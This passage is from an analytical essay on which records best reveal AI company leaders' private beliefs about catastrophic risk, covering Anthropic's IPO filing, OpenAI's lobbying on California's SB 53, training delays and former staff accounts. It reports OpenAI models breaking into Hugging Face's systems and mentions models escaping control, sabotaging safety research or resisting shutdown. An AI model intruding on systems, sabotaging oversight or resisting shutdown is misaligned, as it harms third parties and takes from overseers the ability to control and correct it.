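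The length of the section is also a poor guide. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, was 50,400 words long, and no one thinks its leaders fear a catastrophe for humanity.

Critics have read the same pages in opposite ways. Mills called them an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and in the passive voice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors. Risk factors exist to tell investors how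 they might lose money, so in the passages Ortutay quotes, warnings about systems that escape human control end in the phrase "could adversely affect our business".

Mowshowitz is probably right about the tone, but tone is what lawyers and bankers control most closely. His findings about strategy are better evidence. He found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company has no defensive reason to build its plan around automated research, so the filing supports the view that Anthropic's leaders really do expect it, though it doesn't show whether they expect it to end well.

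Other companies face the same duty to disclose and have written much less.

| Filing | How it treats risks from AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, registration statement, 2026 | Existential risk, misaligned models in internal use, uninsurable catastrophe |
| Microsoft, annual report, fiscal 2024 | Flawed algorithms, biased data, offensive or illegal output |
| Alphabet, annual report, 2023 | Unintended harm to human rights, privacy and employment; lawsuits and damage to reputation |
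| Amazon, annual report, 2023 | Mainly competition and new regulation |

The contrast may be evidence that Anthropic's leaders are more worried, but three other differences would also produce it. AI is Anthropic's whole business and only part of the other companies'. The three annual reports predate the security incidents of 2026. And no research lead at Amazon had said publicly that AI might kill everyone.

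### OpenAI and California's law

Lobbying costs money and can leave a company with new duties, so it may seem a better guide to belief than a warning in a filing. OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 is the most striking case so far.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill while California was considering it in 2025. That August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill the following month. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened the bill by the time Newsom signed it, after lobbying by the technology industry.

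After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the intrusion did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, as Pho noted. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but this was less of a sacrifice because Hugging Face already knew and could have made it public itself.

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team published a post asking California to strengthen the law. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the post also set out a strategy for the absence of substantial federal legislation. OpenAI now supported "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that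 could later become the national standard.

OpenAI's leaders may have thought that state rules were premature until they saw their own models attack another company and realised that the danger was closer than they had supposed. The attack was dramatic new evidence, which ought to change people's minds.

Their interests had changed just as much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported an expert's view that the request might slow competitors while showing regulators and investors that OpenAI cared about safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already borne such costs and delays gains if the law imposes them on its rivals too. Two weeks before the request, OpenAI had announced that it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent,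 including in training and evaluation, so the rule it proposed would have required roughly what it was already doing. The same was true in 2025, when it asked California to accept the EU code, which it had just signed.

SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its framework requirement, which weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted to handicap small competitors. If the new duties had the same exemption, they would apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta, which could afford them, but not to start-ups.

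The wording of the request more likely reflects OpenAI's interests than its executives' beliefs about risk. OpenAI wanted the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly. The wording doesn't cover a model that sabotages its developer's own safety research or resists being shut down, though an executive who had come to fear losing control of AI in general would worry about those too. However, OpenAI may have kept the amendment narrow because it thought legislators would be more likely to pass it.

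OpenAI went further in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company wanted federal law to require independent assessment and to make models pass evaluations before deployment. Those evaluations could hold back OpenAI's own products, so this request is better evidence of private beliefs than the one to California. But the company already faced a federal review of new models, and clear rules may suit it better than unpredictable ones.

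Both requests are weaker evidence because of their timing. Suppose that after a hack like this, 80% of companies whose leaders had become seriously worried would ask for a stricter law, and so would 50% of the rest, to protect themselves. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a reader's estimate that the leaders had become seriously worried from 50% to 62%. If OpenAI had asked in June, with nobody pressing it, the percentages might have been 20% and 4%, which would give a ratio of 5 and raise the estimate to 83%. On balance, the episode shows that OpenAI's leaders thought stricter rules had become better for the company than the existing ones. Some of them probably became more worried as well, but the lobbying adds little to what anyone would guess from the hack itself.

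### Money, delays and departures

A promise of resources for safety work is informative only if the company keeps it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team was to use it over four years to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

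An outsider who counted the announcement as spending would have badly overestimated its value as evidence. The company's internal record of who asked for computing power and who received it would show more about its leaders' priorities than the public promise did. Even that record would not show their estimate of the risk, because an executive might refuse a request after deciding that superintelligence was decades away or that the research was unlikely to succeed. Some safety work also pays for itself because customers want models that follow instructions, so the most revealing budgets are for precautions that customers won't notice.

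Delays are often better evidence of private beliefs because the company gives up sales, but how much better depends on what caused them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late, partly because the company had halted its work after the Hugging Face hack and partly because it then spent longer checking the model's safety. OpenAI said it had stopped some frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems with better isolation, network controls and monitoring.

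Any competent company would have done that much after its models broke into another firm's computers. Even an executive who considered human extinction a ridiculous idea would want the hole closed before training resumed. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold on 18 August, after the two-week pause. Repairs alone don't explain why that run stayed on hold while others restarted. Its size might explain it, if somebody at OpenAI feared what a much more capable model could do. But a company can also postpone a very large run because it lacks chips or hasn't settled on a method, and outsiders can't see which reason applied.

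Axios suggested that the Astra slowdown could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Slowing a model is a larger sacrifice than making a promise. But Axios also wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", and a delay of weeks shows only that an executive is at least somewhat worried. Someone who saw a small chance of a very expensive hack would delay for that long, and so would someone who expected the world to end within ten years but thought a longer delay would let a competitor take the lead.

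Former employees can describe what a company's leaders did in private. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His account is valuable because he had led a safety team that was competing for resources. But he lost that competition and soon joined Anthropic, a rival that benefits from his criticism.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI the same spring, risked more money to speak. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares of former staff who had refused. His refusal is a very clear costly signal of his own belief, but not of the executives' beliefs. He could report what executives said in meetings and which warnings they ignored, but he could only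 guess at their private probabilities, though with more evidence than outsiders had.

Former staff are also an unrepresentative group. People who think the leadership is doing a good job tend to stay, and people who dismiss catastrophic risk seldom write about it when they resign.

### Ranking the records

The table ranks the records by how well they would distinguish a worried executive from an unworried one. It lists complete internal records separately from the excerpts that reach the public because they differ so much.

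| Record | What it costs to mislead | What else could explain it | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete internal messages and risk estimates | Colleagues make decisions on false information | The writer expects a court to read them, or wants to please the recipient | Very well, but outsiders almost never see them |
| A delay that no rule or recent incident forced | Lost sales | The model wasn't ready | Well |
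| A sworn answer to a direct question about probability | Possible prosecution | Careful wording | Fairly well, but hardly anyone asks |
| Spending on precautions that customers don't notice | The money itself | A legal duty, or recruitment | Moderately |
| Lobbying for a rule that would burden the company | The burden, if the rule passes | Fear of something stricter | Moderately before an incident, weakly after one |
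| Accounts by former staff | Lost shares, a damaged career | Grievance, or a new employer | Moderately on leaders' conduct, weakly on their beliefs |
| Excerpts from a lawsuit | Little, since the quotations are genuine | An opponent chose them | Weakly, unless the context is available |
| Risk factors in a securities filing | Investor lawsuits, mainly over omissions | Lawyers list everything | Weakly |

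Internal records rank first as evidence of private beliefs, even though lying in a private message carries almost no penalty. Costly-signal theory explains how someone with a motive to mislead can still be believed. An executive discussing next year's plans with the head of research usually has no such motive, because both need an accurate view of the danger to plan well. Exxon's scientists had the same reason to get their projections right, so those projections were credible without a costly signal.

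A delay is better evidence of private beliefs than testimony because it doesn't depend on anyone asking the right question. Testimony would be better evidence if a court or legislature ever put a chief executive under oath, asked for a numerical estimate of the risk, and followed up with questions about the planning documents.

The records are also more informative together. OpenAI's decision to keep its largest training run on hold could reflect fear or a shortage of chips, and an email in which an executive called that run frightening could be sincere or mere flattery. If the email came before the decision and gave fear as the reason for the hold, neither a chip shortage nor flattery would remain a plausible explanation.
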